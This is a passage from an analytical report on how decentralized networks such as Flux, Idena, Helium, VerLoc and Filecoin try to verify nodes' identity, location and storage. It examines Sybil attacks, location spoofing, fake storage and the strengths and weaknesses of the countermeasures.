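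A pass shows that something at the other end had enough speed and memory at the time of the test. The test would have stopped the old laptop that Mara, the operator in the earlier example, registered as a GPU machine. It might also catch her when she uses the real GPU for video editing, since io.net says a device busy with other jobs can fail for lack of free memory. But a pass doesn't show that she owns the GPU, that she hasn't promised it to someone else, or that it will be free when a customer wants it forty minutes later.

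The cloud computing network Flux has had trouble with availability even though its nodes must pass a performance test before they join. In an undated notice to its community, Flux said that some operators had misused a setting that let them ban applications from their own nodes, in several cases to block legitimate applications altogether. Such a node could be genuine, fast and always online but still closed to customers.

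Flux decided to remove the setting and have its staff review requests to block particular applications. The notice doesn't give the operators' motive. Some may have wanted the rewards without the work, while others may have feared legal trouble from running strangers' software, which Flux accepts as a possible reason for a block. The notice is good evidence that the practice existed, but it gives no numbers to show how widespread it was.

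### How many identities one party can present

None of these tests shows whether two nodes that pass are different machines. Douceur analysed this problem in 2002 by separating entities (the actual parties) from identities (the names they present). A payer that sees only messages can't observe entities directly. It can rely on a trusted authority, test each identity itself, or accept identities that others vouch for.

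A payer that tests identities itself must set a task that one entity could not do for two names at once. Douceur proves that an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant the network will admit can still present ρ identities. If the test is set at the level of a modest home computer, someone with a hundred times that power can pass as a hundred people. Raising the standard shuts out honest owners of modest computers.

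The tests must also be simultaneous. If they take place one after another, the attacker can use the same machine to pass under any number of identities in turn. Storage is a partial exception, because the payer can keep asking for pieces of the data it told each identity to hold.

Vouching makes the problem worse. If a network admits anyone whom 50 existing members have accepted, attackers who control 50 accepted identities can vouch for as many new ones as they like. If 1,000 honest members run their tests at different times, even a single attacker with the minimum resources can present a different name to each group of 50 and get 20 identities accepted.

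Douceur's model favors the defender, since every message from an honest participant arrives and nobody can block the network. His results therefore hold even more strongly in practice. He called three conditions unrealistic: participants have nearly equal resources, everyone runs the tests at the same moment, and each newcomer needs more vouchers than there are dishonest participants.

False identities are profitable when the network pays per node or per person, as when one person enters a contest from several accounts. If the network instead pays strictly by measured computing power and tests everyone at once, an operator gains nothing by presenting one powerful machine as ten weak ones, because the ten rewards add up to what the one machine would have earned.

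### What networks charge for an identity

Since networks can rarely rule out false identities, most try to make each one expensive. Flux does this directly by requiring a stake, a deposit of 1,000 of its tokens for a node in its smallest class and 40,000 for one in its largest. Running a hundred of the smallest nodes therefore ties up 100,000 tokens. But operators get their deposits back when they leave, so the cost is what the money could have earned elsewhere, plus the risk of losing it if the network can detect cheating. A rich operator can afford many identities, and a stake doesn't reveal that they belong to the same person.

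A timed puzzle requires all operators, including honest ones, to use hardware and electricity at every test, whereas a deposit is made once. On io.net's schedule, a device may spend up to a quarter of each hour proving that it can do the work.

Another approach is to put a secret key in each device, so that a second identity requires a second device. If this fails, one physical device can register under several identifiers and claim several rewards, which Jiang and colleagues call a "hardware-level Sybil attack". Cryptographic techniques can let a device prove that it is eligible without revealing which device it is, but they still require whoever enrolled the device to have checked that it was real. Douceur similarly pointed out that hardware keys replace an open authority with a hidden one, the company that issues them.

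A key alone also doesn't prove that a separate computer exists if the rules allow the security chip to be imitated in software. Flux's *How to Install Arcane OS* calls for a security chip on ordinary machines but allows a virtual one on virtual machines. The security firm Halborn audited the system and found that its start-up check gave baseline protection but did not guarantee that all the software loaded at start-up was unaltered. Halborn recommended stronger cryptographic checks.

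Some networks use internet addresses as a cheaper substitute for keys. Storj, which pays people to store data on their own disks, treats all nodes within a block of 256 neighbouring addresses as one when it decides where to put data. According to calculations in *Enterprise SNO Members*, a thread on Storj's forum, ten nodes in the same block each receive a tenth of the traffic that one would get alone, so adding the other nine brings in no extra traffic.

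Storj tries to avoid keeping several pieces of the same file in one building, where a fire could destroy them together. According to a reply in *IP Filtering, Deep Dive*, the company had no better filter at the time. IP addresses indicate location only roughly, because strangers in the same town may share an address block and one building may have connections in several blocks. Douceur also warned that a change in how the internet assigns addresses can weaken such a rule even if nobody at the network changes the rule itself.

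Storj needed nodes that would not fail together, and one person can provide these by using several sites, so the filter was never meant to limit each person to one node. In *Is it allowed for SNO's to run multiple IP's*, Storj said it had "no problem" with operators running as many nodes on as many addresses as they wanted, and that balancing the data was its own job.

Identity checks are the most direct answer to Douceur. An authority verifies each participant and issues each one a single certificate. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* calls trusted certification the only method that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely, but adds that Douceur gave no way to ensure each participant gets only one certificate. In practice somebody has to do this by hand or in person, which is slow and expensive. The authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

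### Real people, one operator

Even a perfect identity check would establish only that no two accounts belong to the same person, not that each person acts free of someone else's direction. Idena, a blockchain launched in August 2019, came close to ensuring that its participants were distinct but failed to ensure that they were independent. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) traces what happened up to May 2022.

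Idena was meant to limit each person to one account, one vote and one reward. Every one to three weeks, all participants had to log in at the same moment and solve six puzzles in two minutes. Each puzzle showed a set of pictures that told a story in one order and made no sense in another. Bots failed to create accounts this way during the period studied, though the researchers warn that newer AI models might do better. They estimated from anecdotal evidence that few people could solve two sets of puzzles in the time and hardly anyone could solve three.

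This test came close to meeting Douceur's conditions. Everyone took it at the same time, and the scarce resource was human attention, which varies far less from person to person than computing power does.

Idena also discouraged people from selling their accounts. It locked a fifth of each account's rewards as a stake. Anyone with the account's secret key could withdraw the stake, which closed the account, so a buyer could never be sure that the seller wouldn't keep a copy of the key and take the money. Having to keep passing the puzzles also deterred buyers.

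Instead of buying accounts, some operators paid people to solve the puzzles and kept control of the keys, in some cases by supplying altered software that hid the key from the participant. In 2020 a Russian operator told Idena's team that he had found more than 500 people willing to take part for pay. Operators could pay participants the local wage and keep the rest of what the account earned. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate that an account earned at least $6.40 per hour of a participant's time, and $56 at the median, when median wages were about $2.18 an hour in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia.

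Idena required every account to run its own node, so operators controlling many accounts set up a separate server for each, with its own network address. The addresses therefore didn't show which accounts were linked. The links became visible when many accounts sent their rewards to the same wallet at the same time. Idena added warnings to the puzzle images to tell participants what was going on, but these had little effect.

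In March 2021 Idena tried to bring the pools into the open by letting accounts join one officially and share a single node. This made many pools visible but also more profitable. Take a pool of *a* accounts, each earning *c* from the puzzle sessions and *m* from running the blockchain, with a cost of *t* for the participant's time and *n* for a node. Its profit had been

a(c + m − t − n)

and now became

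a(c + m − t) − n.

The pool saved the cost of every node but one, or (a − 1)n, while a person with a single account saved nothing. Between June 2021 and May 2022, pools of more than 15 accounts grew from 22% of the network to 61%, and solo accounts shrank from 62% to 27%. Since total rewards were fixed, the growth of these pools reduced what solo participants earned.

The researchers then examined all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts. Every one showed signs that an outsider held members' keys, such as many accounts making the same transaction together. Counting pools with financial ties as one, the researchers found 23 entities. In May 2022, these entities controlled at least about 40% of accounts and the distribution of about 48% of rewards. Three entities controlled about 19% of accounts and 24% of rewards.

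These figures are better evidence of who controlled the accounts than of how the participants felt about it. Informed people who had asked a trusted operator to handle the technical work could have produced the same transfers. Ohlhaver and colleagues argue that most participants were "puppets" who didn't understand what they had given up. They note that nobody advertised such a service or complained about it, and that two operators, who together had about 14% of accounts, confirmed that they paid participants. The lack of advertising and complaints is weak evidence, especially since the participants may never have visited Idena's forums. But whoever holds an account's keys can move its money and act for it, whether or not its owner agreed.

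Mikhail Nikulin, who co-wrote the analysis with Paula Berman, is a founder of Idena, and both hold its token. He has little to gain from inventing such a failure, though he might welcome a case for the system that replaced the failed one. The analysis leaves out 84 pools of 15 to 100 accounts each, so the true concentration may have been higher.

Pools did not gain full control of Idena because each official pool had one vote, however many accounts it held. In May 2022 the larger pools held 61% of accounts but only about 2.4% of votes, while solo accounts held about 89% of votes. Solo participants used their majority to change the system so that an account's stake also counted. A pool could have split into separate nodes and regained its votes after three puzzle sessions, but the researchers saw no pool try it. Operators preferred the savings from sharing one node to the votes they would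 have regained.

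## Checking where a node is and what it covers

Real machines with independent owners may still be in the wrong place. This matters most on a wireless network, because customers can use a radio only if it is near them. Helium paid for coverage of particular places and relied on neighbouring radios to check each other. An owner with enough radios could therefore supply both the radio being checked and the neighbours checking it.

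### Radios that vouch for each other

Helium's first network carries small messages from low-power devices, such as dog-tracking collars. Its radios, called hotspots, sold for about $400 in early 2022. Their owners earned tokens for passing on customers' data and providing coverage.

Helium paid for coverage through a procedure called proof-of-coverage. A hotspot sent out a short radio signal, or beacon. Any hotspots that picked it up, called witnesses, reported it, and the network paid both the sender and the witnesses. The Helium Foundation quotes documentation that describes the aim as verifying that hotspots are "honestly representing their location" and their coverage. (The proposal that retires these rewards took effect on 29 July 2026, according to Solana Compass.)

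A witness report shows that two radios were within range of each other, but not where either of them was, because owners declared the positions of their own hotspots. An owner could keep ten hotspots in a bedroom and declare them at ten points across an uninhabited valley. Each would receive beacons from the other nine, so a single round of beacons would produce 90 reports. The reports would be correct that the radios heard each other, but the network would pay for coverage of a valley where there were no radios.

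Helium accepted a witness only if it was at least 300 metres from the sender. This rule would have disqualified every witness in the bedroom if the network had used their actual positions, but it calculated distances from the declared ones.

RAKwireless describes the usual pattern as a cluster of hotspots declared in a place with no genuine ones, perhaps in the Arctic Circle, while all the radios run in someone's bedroom in a small American town. Choosing an empty place helps the cheater because there are no honest hotspots nearby whose reports could contradict the declared location.

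Cheats on Helium had an easier task than Douceur's attackers, who needed a foothold among the existing members. Only hotspots within radio range could act as witnesses, so ten false hotspots in a valley with no others supplied all the evidence about that valley, even on a network of 400,000.

False locations also harm customers. RAKwireless gives the example of someone who plans a project around the declared coverage and then finds that some crucial hotspots are somewhere else.

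### What an outside test of coverage found

Researchers at the University of California San Diego studied Helium from the customer's side and presented their work at the 2021 Internet Measurement Conference. One of them, Alex Yen, summarised the study in APNIC's *Measuring a decentralized network* (2022). The team used Helium's public ledger to examine who owned hotspots and where they were, then tested the service with its own device.

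Most owners listed in the ledger had only one or two hotspots, which the researchers took as a hint that the network was not run by a few big players, although the ledger counts accounts rather than people. The researchers also found that over half of the connected hotspots couldn't receive incoming connections, usually because of a firewall or home router, so they needed another hotspot to relay data to them.

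Researchers first tested the service by putting a device in the same room as a hotspot and having it send data continuously for several days. Only 73% of the messages arrived. They then walked a set route through a city, sending messages and recording which ones the network acknowledged. On a map, they drew a circle around each hotspot with a radius of 300 metres, a distance taken from Helium's rule for witnesses, but the circles were a poor guide to where messages got through.

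The study measured service quality, not fraud. A message may fail on a city street because a building blocked it or because the hotspot on the map isn't there, and the walk couldn't show which.

But the study does show why silence is poor evidence that a hotspot is missing. More than a quarter of the messages failed even with a hotspot in the room. If beacons between neighbours were lost at the same rate, an honest witness would miss three in a row about 2% of the time (0.27³). To reject implausible reports, a network also needs to know which hotspots could have heard each other, and the poor fit of the circles suggests that distance alone is not enough to determine this.

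### The first denylist and its appeals

In January 2022, Helium's community approved a denylist that used simple measurements and learning algorithms to identify suspected cheats. At that time, other hotspots, called challengers, started each coverage test. Nova Labs explained that hotspots running Helium's or RAK's software would stop challenging listed hotspots and discard their witness reports. Other manufacturers could choose whether to use the list, so at first it did not bind the whole network. Later, central servers applied it when they calculated rewards.

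A listed hotspot could still carry customers' data. Helium says this matters when a listing is a mistake. It protects customers as long as the owner leaves the hotspot running, but the owner has less reason to do so after losing the coverage rewards.

Volunteers did their own checks through a website called Suspots, which used 13 named warning signs. RAKwireless found it useful but complained that some signs had no technical explanation, and asked how a program could establish that a location was "impossible". One of the signs was high rewards, which a well-placed honest hotspot would also earn.

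From October 2022, owners who thought Nova Labs had listed them by mistake applied for removal through another site, Crowdspot, where volunteers reviewed their evidence. Helium's *IOT Denylist Evolution* describes how this system broke down. The detection had a "small but noticeable" rate of false flags. Many owners applied several times for the same hotspot, and a large set of requests contained false information about hotspots that belonged on the list. The volunteers soon had more requests than they could handle, and the team was hard to keep staffed and motivated. Some hotspots stayed on the list for weeks or months before anyone looked at their case.

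In a made-up example, a network has 400,000 hotspots, of which 20,000 are false. The detector has listed all the false ones and 0.5% of the honest ones, or 1,900. If reviewers receive one request for each listed honest hotspot and two for each false one, they must read 41,900 requests, fewer than one in twenty of them justified. At ten minutes each, this takes about 7,000 hours, or three and a half years for one person working full time. Cheats lose nothing by applying, and each of their requests makes honest owners wait longer.

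### Hills and shared witnesses

On 21 August 2023, Helium replaced the list with one that it would regenerate every week. Automatic tests, called classifiers, each scored a hotspot from 0 to 1 on how likely it was to be providing proper coverage, and a weighted combination of these scores gave the final score. The two main tests checked whether a hotspot could really have received the signals it reported, which the 300-metre circles had failed to show.

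One test looks for hills. Helium's signals generally need a clear line of sight, and NASA has published elevation data from a space shuttle mission that mapped the Earth's terrain. For each pair of hotspots that reported hearing each other, the test draws a straight line between their declared positions and measures how much ground rises above it. The result is zero if the line is clear and large if it passes through a mountain. The test collects these results over several days and flags a hotspot whose total is more than three standard deviations from the network average. (The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread around their average.)

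If honest scores followed a bell curve, a threshold of three standard deviations would still flag about one honest hotspot in 740 by chance, or 540 out of 400,000. Real scores are unlikely to fit the curve so neatly, since some honest owners live among hills and others on plains. An honest hotspot could also fail because of its neighbours. If it picks up beacons from a cluster whose owner has falsely declared the cluster to be on the far side of a ridge, the honest hotspot's own reports look impossible.

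A less obvious weakness of a threshold based on the network average is that the average includes the cheats' own scores. Suppose one hotspot in ten is false and scores 100, while all the others score zero. The average is 10 and the standard deviation is 30, so a threshold three standard deviations above the average is 100. With any larger share of cheats, the threshold rises above 100 and none of them is caught. Whatever the scores, no more than a tenth of them can lie three or more standard deviations above their average. Helium could avoid this problem by calculating the average from hotspots it already trusts or by lowering the threshold, which it reserved the right to adjust.

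The other test compares lists of witnesses. Two hotspots on the same street should have mostly the same witnesses, while two on opposite sides of a county may have none in common. Helium measures the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of witnesses on both lists divided by the number on either. If one hotspot has 12 witnesses, another has 10, and 6 appear on both lists, the index is 6/16, or 0.375. (Helium's page describes the division upside down.)

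The index falls as the distance between honest hotspots grows. In the bedroom cluster, it stays high however far apart the owner claims the radios are, because they are all in the same place. Helium says overlap that doesn't fall with distance is a strong sign that the hotspots are close together or that someone is artificially passing reports between them.

Helium also calculates the overlap separately for the beacons a hotspot sends and the ones it hears. These figures should differ because real installations vary in position, antenna quality and nearby interference. A hotspot on a hill, for example, may hear many poorly placed hotspots in the suburb below that can't hear each other. If the two figures are nearly identical for one neighbour after another, the hotspot goes on the list. A cheat therefore has to imitate these differences as well as the range of real radio.

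### Challenging the algorithm instead of the listing

The new system ended individual appeals. Owners could challenge the algorithm only by analysing all the hotspots it had flagged and proving that it was flawed. Helium argued that this would reduce errors for everybody and avoid human reviews that could never keep up.

This is a reasonable answer to the flood of false requests, because a cheat gains little from an argument that has to hold for thousands of other hotspots. But it is hard on someone with a single hotspot and a good explanation. The algorithm may be right 99 times in 100, which leaves the hundredth owner without rewards and with no flaw to prove. That owner is also the least likely to be able to analyse the entire list.

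Helium softened the rule with time limits. If a hotspot's behaviour changed, it would come off the list automatically within seven days. Staff could add hotspots by hand in an emergency, but those entries lapsed after 14 days, so staff had to improve the algorithm to make an exclusion last. An owner who had declared the wrong position by accident could correct it and be earning again a week later. On a later help page, Helium suggests that owners whose position was right all along, and who therefore have nothing to correct, ask for "further analysis" in a community chat channel, so some human review seems to have remained, at least informally.

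The quick release helps cheats too. A hotspot loses coverage rewards while it is on the list, but proof-of-coverage takes no stake from its owner. Someone with many hotspots can therefore change how some of them behave, wait for the next weekly list and see which are still on it.

Helium promised that the criteria would be public and that anyone could reproduce them from public data, but said it might withhold the exact code so that cheats would take longer to defeat it. It also promised a scorecard for each listed hotspot with the result of every classifier. A skilled outsider could use the criteria and scorecard to check whether a line of sight really passes through a hill. But without the code, they would struggle to show that the program had miscalculated, which is what an appeal has to prove.

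In early 2022 Helium's chief executive said the company planned to open-source everything, including its detection scripts, once the community had taken over the denylist. Under the 2023 plan, secrecy would also be temporary. Helium would use the denylist to respond quickly to new forms of cheating, then move the methods that worked into the reward system as open-source code, after a community vote.

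### Excluding a whole region

By September 2024, at least one participant had given up on telling honest hotspots from false ones in part of the network. *HIP 137* (BFGNeil, 2024), a Helium Improvement Proposal, called for ending coverage rewards for every hotspot on CN470, a set of radio frequencies used in China. The region was receiving about 9.7 million tokens per reward period, or 13.6% of the total for coverage and data, while customers there used about 1.5 cents' worth of data. Detection methods attributed more than 86.9% of the region's tokens to gaming.

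BFGNeil wrote that the cheating was easy to see by eye but hard for a program to detect. Terrain models worked in places with enough legitimate coverage to compare against, and this region had almost none. The models also depended on other details that owners declared themselves, so a false declaration could defeat them.

By these figures, honest owners may have been receiving up to 1.3 million tokens per period, all of which they would have lost under the ban. The proposal also called for permanently listing any hotspot ever declared in the region, including those since moved elsewhere. BFGNeil acknowledged both drawbacks. He also expected some of the savings to go to cheats in other regions who were harder to identify, and noted that the ban would miss cheats in China who used a different set of frequencies.

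The tiny amount of data is good evidence that the network was paying far too much for coverage there. It is not good evidence that the hotspots were fake, because a real hotspot in a place with no customers would carry no data either.

### Location on the mobile network

Helium's second network, which serves mobile phones, gave owners a stronger reason to lie about location because it paid more in some places than in others. In HIP 118, zer0tweets and jpad said so and called the existing checks, which used satellite positioning and a commercial location service called Skyhook, "potentially spoofable".

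The Helium community disagreed about who should have the power to act. The proposal HIP 108 would have required manufacturers to suspend hotspots when they had "reasonable evidence" of harmful activity. Voters rejected HIP 107, another attempt to close loopholes. Zyvoloski (2024) attributed the defeat to the power it would have given service providers (the companies that sell phone plans on the network) to ban devices, but he cited no survey of voters.

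Zyvoloski's own proposal, HIP 119, used fixed distances instead of anyone's judgement. An indoor hotspot would earn its full trust score if Skyhook placed it within 200 metres of its declared position, a quarter of the score up to 300 metres, and nothing beyond that. Outdoor models contain satellite receivers, so their limits were stricter, at 75 and 100 metres. The bonus for favoured locations required a match within 50 metres. Zyvoloski said he had tested ways of cheating but would not describe them, for the safety of the network. He also warned that Skyhook is less accurate where there are few other Wi-Fi signals, so honest owners in thinly populated areas might earn less.

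*HIP 125* (jhella and jaym2518, May 2024) proposed cancelling the location bonus for hotspots caught in malicious activity. HIP 131 required owners in the most valuable areas to prove their location before they could earn anything. The proof came from call detail records, in which phone companies log the towers their customers' phones use. Helium Mobile's *How does HIP-131/133 Verification Work?* describes a subscriber walking or driving while using data through a partner company's tower, until the phone comes within range of a Helium hotspot and switches to it. The hotspot passes if its declared position is close to the tower.

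This is better evidence than a report from a neighbouring hotspot, because the owner doesn't control the phone company's tower. But Helium Mobile's *What is the CDR Verification Process?* overstates the evidence in saying the process ensures the hotspot is at the address its owner declared. A tower may serve a large area, so the record can place a hotspot in the right neighbourhood but can't confirm its address or locate it to within the 50 metres that Zyvoloski wanted for bonus payments.

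The check also shifted the burden of proof to hotspot owners. Hotspots on Helium's first network earned rewards until a classifier flagged them, but a mobile hotspot without a matching call record earned nothing. An honest owner on a quiet street might wait a long time for a subscriber to pass. HeliumGeek's *Understanding HIP131 and Its Impact on Your Mobile PoC Rewards* advises owners who subscribe to Helium Mobile to connect their own phones and try making a call, and says rewards can then take up to a week to return. HIP 133, also in Helium's collection, later extended the requirement temporarily to all areas.

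Helium also paid phone users to help map its coverage. Helium Mobile explained that, under HIP 79, subscribers could earn tokens by sharing their phones' locations, which would show where the network needed more hotspots. They could also earn tokens by confirming the coverage of existing hotspots, a check meant partly to prevent gaming. The pool for mapping rose from 10% to 20% of the mobile network's tokens.

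This gave the people supplying the evidence a reason to fake it. *HIP 148* (madninja, September 2025) reported that cheats had used "sophisticated techniques" to fake location data and had "polluted the mapping data set substantially", which made extra work for the people cleaning it up. Fewer than 5% of the mapping records came from a phone that had connected to a Helium hotspot, and the share was even lower after excluding the connections that owners had to make for the call-record check. *HIP 148* proposed cutting the mapping reward to zero.

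Besides fraud, madninja argued against mapping because the software drained phone batteries, many ordinary subscribers switched it off, and phone companies' own records were a better guide to where the network needed hotspots. The proposal would also have raised the share of tokens going to service providers from 10% to 24%, and Nova Labs was the only service provider. So the statement about polluted data supported a change that would benefit the company, and madninja didn't estimate how many records were false. The statement is still damaging for a network to publish about its own map, and it fits with zer0tweets and jpad's earlier warning that cheats might be able to fake the satellite and Skyhook checks.

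### Location evidence from outside the neighbourhood

Some designs rely on an outside service to locate nodes. *GPoS* (2025) proposes giving validators more or less influence on a blockchain according to where they are, so that they don't all end up in the same few countries. It assumes that such a service has already located them. The most common one is a database that matches internet addresses to places, and these databases contain errors. *VerLoc* (Kohls and Diaz, 2021) cites earlier research that found 194 of 6,042 relays on the Tor anonymity network in a different country from the one in the database.

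Kohls and Diaz designed VerLoc, which times messages between nodes to check their locations without a trusted service. Signals on the internet travel at no more than about two-thirds of the speed of light, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a node replies in 10 milliseconds, the round trip covered at most 2,000 kilometres, so the node is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Measurements from several directions narrow down the area where the node could be.

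A node can delay its reply to seem further away, but it can't make the signal travel faster. It also can't reply early, because the reply must repeat a random number from the tester's message. Suppose a server in Frankfurt claims to be in Lisbon, about 1,900 kilometres away. It can fool a tester in Frankfurt by waiting before it answers. But a tester in Lisbon would expect a reply almost at once, and the server's reply would take at least 19 milliseconds to arrive.

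The cheat can get round this only if the tester in Lisbon is an accomplice, so VerLoc doesn't let nodes choose who tests them. It uses a random number, published after all the nodes have registered, to assign each one roughly 40 to 80 partners from across the network. Each pair measures in both directions, sends 200 messages and keeps the fastest time, which congestion has distorted least. The system then looks for the node position that best fits all the measurements and calculates what share of them is physically plausible.

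In simulations with 1,000 nodes across 15 European countries, VerLoc's median error was 103 kilometres, and it placed nodes in the right country 92% of the time. On Nym, a privacy network with a prototype installed on about 3,460 nodes, the median error was 60 kilometres. Diaz was working for Nym's developer at the time. In the simulated attacks, cheats needed more than 20% of the nodes to reduce accuracy for honest ones, and more than 30% to get false locations accepted.

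VerLoc uses nodes' reported positions as reference points, so it assumes that most nodes report them honestly. Random assignment of partners makes this assumption far safer than it was on Helium. An operator with 10% of the nodes on VerLoc would supply about eight of a node's 80 partners, whereas ten hotspots in an empty valley supplied all of each other's witnesses. However, the 20% limit applies to nodes, not operators, so VerLoc still needs a separate defence against Sybil attacks. Its precision also limits its uses, since an error of 60 kilometres is acceptable for choosing servers in different countries but too large for checking whether a radio is on the right street.

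Hivemapper pays drivers in tokens for dashboard camera footage, which it processes and sells as map data. Fortune (2022) reported that by December 2022 the company had taken 5,500 advance orders for its cameras from 66 countries and shipped 590 of them. Footage is harder to fake than a declared position because a buyer can compare the buildings and signs in it with older pictures, satellite maps or another driver's recording of the same road. The comparison is only useful if the other source is genuine and independent. Such sources are hardest to get for roads nobody has filmed before, which are also the roads a new map most needs.

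## Checking that data is stored and worth storing

A payer can test storage more directly than location, because it can ask for random pieces of the data at any time. Before the storage network Filecoin existed, computer scientists had designed tests in which a machine proves that it has a file without sending the whole file. Protocol Labs' *Filecoin* (2017), the network's design paper, points out that these tests show only that the machine could produce the data when asked. It might have fetched the data from elsewhere a moment earlier.

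### Three ways to fake a stored copy

Protocol Labs names three ways for a storage provider to get paid for storage it isn't providing. In a Sybil attack, the provider poses as several participants, each paid to keep a copy of the same file, but keeps only one copy. In an outsourcing attack, it promises to store more data than its disks can hold and fetches the data from another provider when tested. In a generation attack, it claims to store an enormous file but uses a small program to produce the data whenever it is tested. Providers would have had an incentive to try a generation attack on Filecoin, where a provider's chance of earning the reward for a new block rises with the amount of data it stores.

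Filecoin addresses all three with proof of replication. Before storing a file, the provider has to seal it, which means scrambling the data with the provider's own key in a slow calculation. The steps have to run one after another, so extra machines don't speed it up. The provider publishes a fingerprint of the scrambled version (the replica) and a proof that it sealed the file correctly. Each later test picks a random position in the replica, and the provider must prove that it has the piece at that position.

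Ten identities storing the same file have ten different keys and therefore ten replicas, which take up ten times the space. A provider who fetches the original file from someone else, or generates it, has to seal it again before answering. Sealing is meant to take 10 to 100 times as long as an honest answer. If an honest provider needs one minute, a cheat needs at least ten and will miss a five-minute deadline. The scheme therefore depends on nobody finding a much faster way to seal.

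A provider could still pass one test and then delete the replica. Testing every minute would prevent this but would flood the blockchain with proofs. Protocol Labs' alternative, proof of spacetime, has the provider answer a long chain of tests, each calculated from the previous answer, and compress the chain into one short proof. The first test comes from a random number on the blockchain, so the provider can't prepare the chain in advance. On the live network, providers must submit proofs every day or lose part of their stake, according to Filecoin's *Verified deals*.

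None of these proofs can show whether the stored data has any value. A replica made from random numbers takes up as much disk space as one made from medical records and passes the same tests. Proof of replication defeats the generation attack by making the junk data take up real disk space. Filecoin openly rewards providers for proving that they have set aside disk space with no customer data on it, which it calls committed capacity.

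The proofs also don't show that customers can get their files back, so a provider can pass every daily proof for years without delivering a file. Sealed data is slow to read, so providers who took on large public datasets agreed to also keep an ordinary copy ready for download. The core protocol doesn't enforce this agreement, according to FIL Spark, a service that tests whether people can retrieve data from Filecoin.

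### Ten times the reward for useful data

Since software couldn't judge whether data was useful, Filecoin gave the job to people. Under Filecoin Plus, which dates from 2020, reviewers (first called notaries, now allocators) question clients who want to store data and decide whether the data is worth storing. Approved clients receive an allowance called datacap, which they can't sell. They spend it when a provider agrees to store their data.

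Certified data counts ten times as much as anything else when the network distributes rewards, so 32 gibibytes of it count as 320. The provider must also put up ten times the stake, and pays ten times the penalty if it fails its daily proofs. But these penalties are for losing data, so a provider that obtains datacap for worthless files and stores them reliably never has to pay them.

The multiplier doesn't add to the total reward, so providers with certified data gain at the expense of those without it. Suppose 100 providers with equal disks share 1,000 tokens a day, or 10 each. If ten of them obtain certified data, those ten earn about 53 tokens each and the others about 5. Once 90 have certified data, they earn about 11 each, hardly more than at the start, and the other ten earn about 1.1. The first providers to obtain datacap therefore gain a great deal, while later ones need it to avoid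 losing most of their income.

In August 2023, Tom, Vik and colleagues at CryptoEconLab, a research group that studies Filecoin's economics, published *Is Filecoin Plus essential for Filecoin*. They reported that providers had responded by raising certified data from less than 1% of the storage they added each day to about 90% in one year. Certified data still made up only about 12% of all storage on the network, because most of the older disks held no customer data.

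### A model in which cheating pays best

Tom and colleagues compared the yearly costs and income of six kinds of provider to find out whether using the programme honestly was the most profitable choice. One offered empty disks, one stored certified data honestly, and one stored paying customers' data without certification. The other three obtained datacap dishonestly. The first of these made no attempt to hide its cheating. It kept no spare copy, used little bandwidth, spent nothing on finding customers and faced no penalty. The second paid for a spare copy and enough bandwidth to pass a retrieval test. The third did the same but also faced a hypothetical fine.

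Costs and token prices vary widely, so the analysts ran many simulated scenarios, drawing each cost and income figure at random from a range they considered plausible. The undisguised cheat earned the most in 80% of the scenarios and the honest certified provider in the other 20%.

The 80% is a share of modelled scenarios, not of providers, and it would be the same if every real provider were honest. It also depends heavily on the assumed ranges. Honest and cheating providers both collect the tenfold reward, and the honest provider's only advantage is what its customers pay. The 80% therefore mostly reflects how often the assumed customer payments were less than the assumed extra costs of honest service.

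One of the analysts' illustrations makes it possible to see which remedies could work. It assumes that empty storage costs $30 per tebibyte (about 1,100 gigabytes) a year, honest certified storage costs four times as much, and customers pay $16. Let R be the yearly network reward for a tebibyte of empty storage and m the multiplier for certified data. Honest certified storage then earns more than empty storage if

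mR + 16 − 120 > R − 30,

or (m − 1)R > 74. With a multiplier of 10, R has to be above about $8.20. When the token's price falls, R falls with it, and the network needs a larger multiplier. Tom and colleagues put the minimum between 3 and 30, depending on conditions, and suggested adjusting it automatically to keep a chosen balance between data and empty disks.

A cheat whose costs are $40, an invented figure, earns 10R − 40. The honest provider earns 10R − 104, so the cheat is $64 ahead at any token price. A larger multiplier can give providers a reason to take certified data instead of leaving disks empty, but it raises both incomes equally, so it gives them no reason to take real data instead of fake. To discourage faking, the network has to raise the cheat's costs. In the model, honest storage becomes the best choice once retrieval tests or penalties make cheating expensive enough.

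This is why Tom and colleagues wanted to keep the programme and repair it. They proposed giving out datacap only if the data passed retrieval tests. They also proposed a formal dispute procedure, in which a challenger would question ever smaller parts of an allocation until trusted judges could decide the case. A losing provider might pay a fine or have its datacap suspended, and a losing challenger might pay the costs.

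Without the multiplier, they argued, providers would go back to empty disks. Uncertified customer data had never exceeded 0.3% of storage. Even if it had kept growing at its first-year rate, it would have reached only about 1.5% by 2023, compared with 12% for certified data. But nearly 45% of all datacap had unresolved disputes in at least one of three monitoring tools. If 45% of the certified data had been worthless, the rest would still have made up 6.6% of storage, more than four times the 1.5% projected for uncertified data.

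A participant called flyworker had raised another weakness of the comparison in a governance discussion that January. Providers can earn so much by storing certified data that they will take it for nothing, so customers have little reason to pay for storage. On this view, Filecoin Plus made uncertified storage rare. Projecting from the first year, before certified data took over, partly answers the objection, but one year of growth from almost nothing is a poor guide to the next two. The analysts also disclosed a vested interest in the network's success.

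### What participants reported

Herrehesse (2023) opened issue 813, *Combatting Fraud and Maintaining Integrity*, in Filecoin's official notary-governance repository, alleging that applicants had set up fake websites, impersonated real companies and obtained datacap for data that was empty or didn't exist. The complaint also alleged that some large providers had worked together on hundreds of requests to convert their empty disks to certified storage. Herrehesse wrote that only a small percentage of large providers played fair, but gave no count.

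The most telling reply came from dkkapur, listed in the repository as a collaborator, who had less reason to exaggerate. He found none of the examples surprising and agreed there was "widespread abuse", but thought the programme's overall effect was neutral to positive. He wanted to reduce abuse to less than 5%, but didn't say how high it was at the time or how to measure it.

Herrehesse proposed requiring at least six copies of each dataset on three continents, as well as identity checks and proof of each provider's location. Another participant, xinaxu, said that with six copies, each available 90% of the time, customers could reach at least one copy 99.9999% of the time. This is correct if the copies fail independently. If one operator runs all six under different names, they may all go offline together, and the figure could be as low as 90%.

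A third participant, cbtan21, described a simpler way round such rules. In a group of four, six or ten providers who know each other, one member can apply for datacap, keep one copy of the data and give the other copies to the rest. The copies would be real and in different places, so cbtan21 wasn't sure whether the programme would count this as abuse. The arrangement would still let the group collect the tenfold reward indefinitely without an outside customer.

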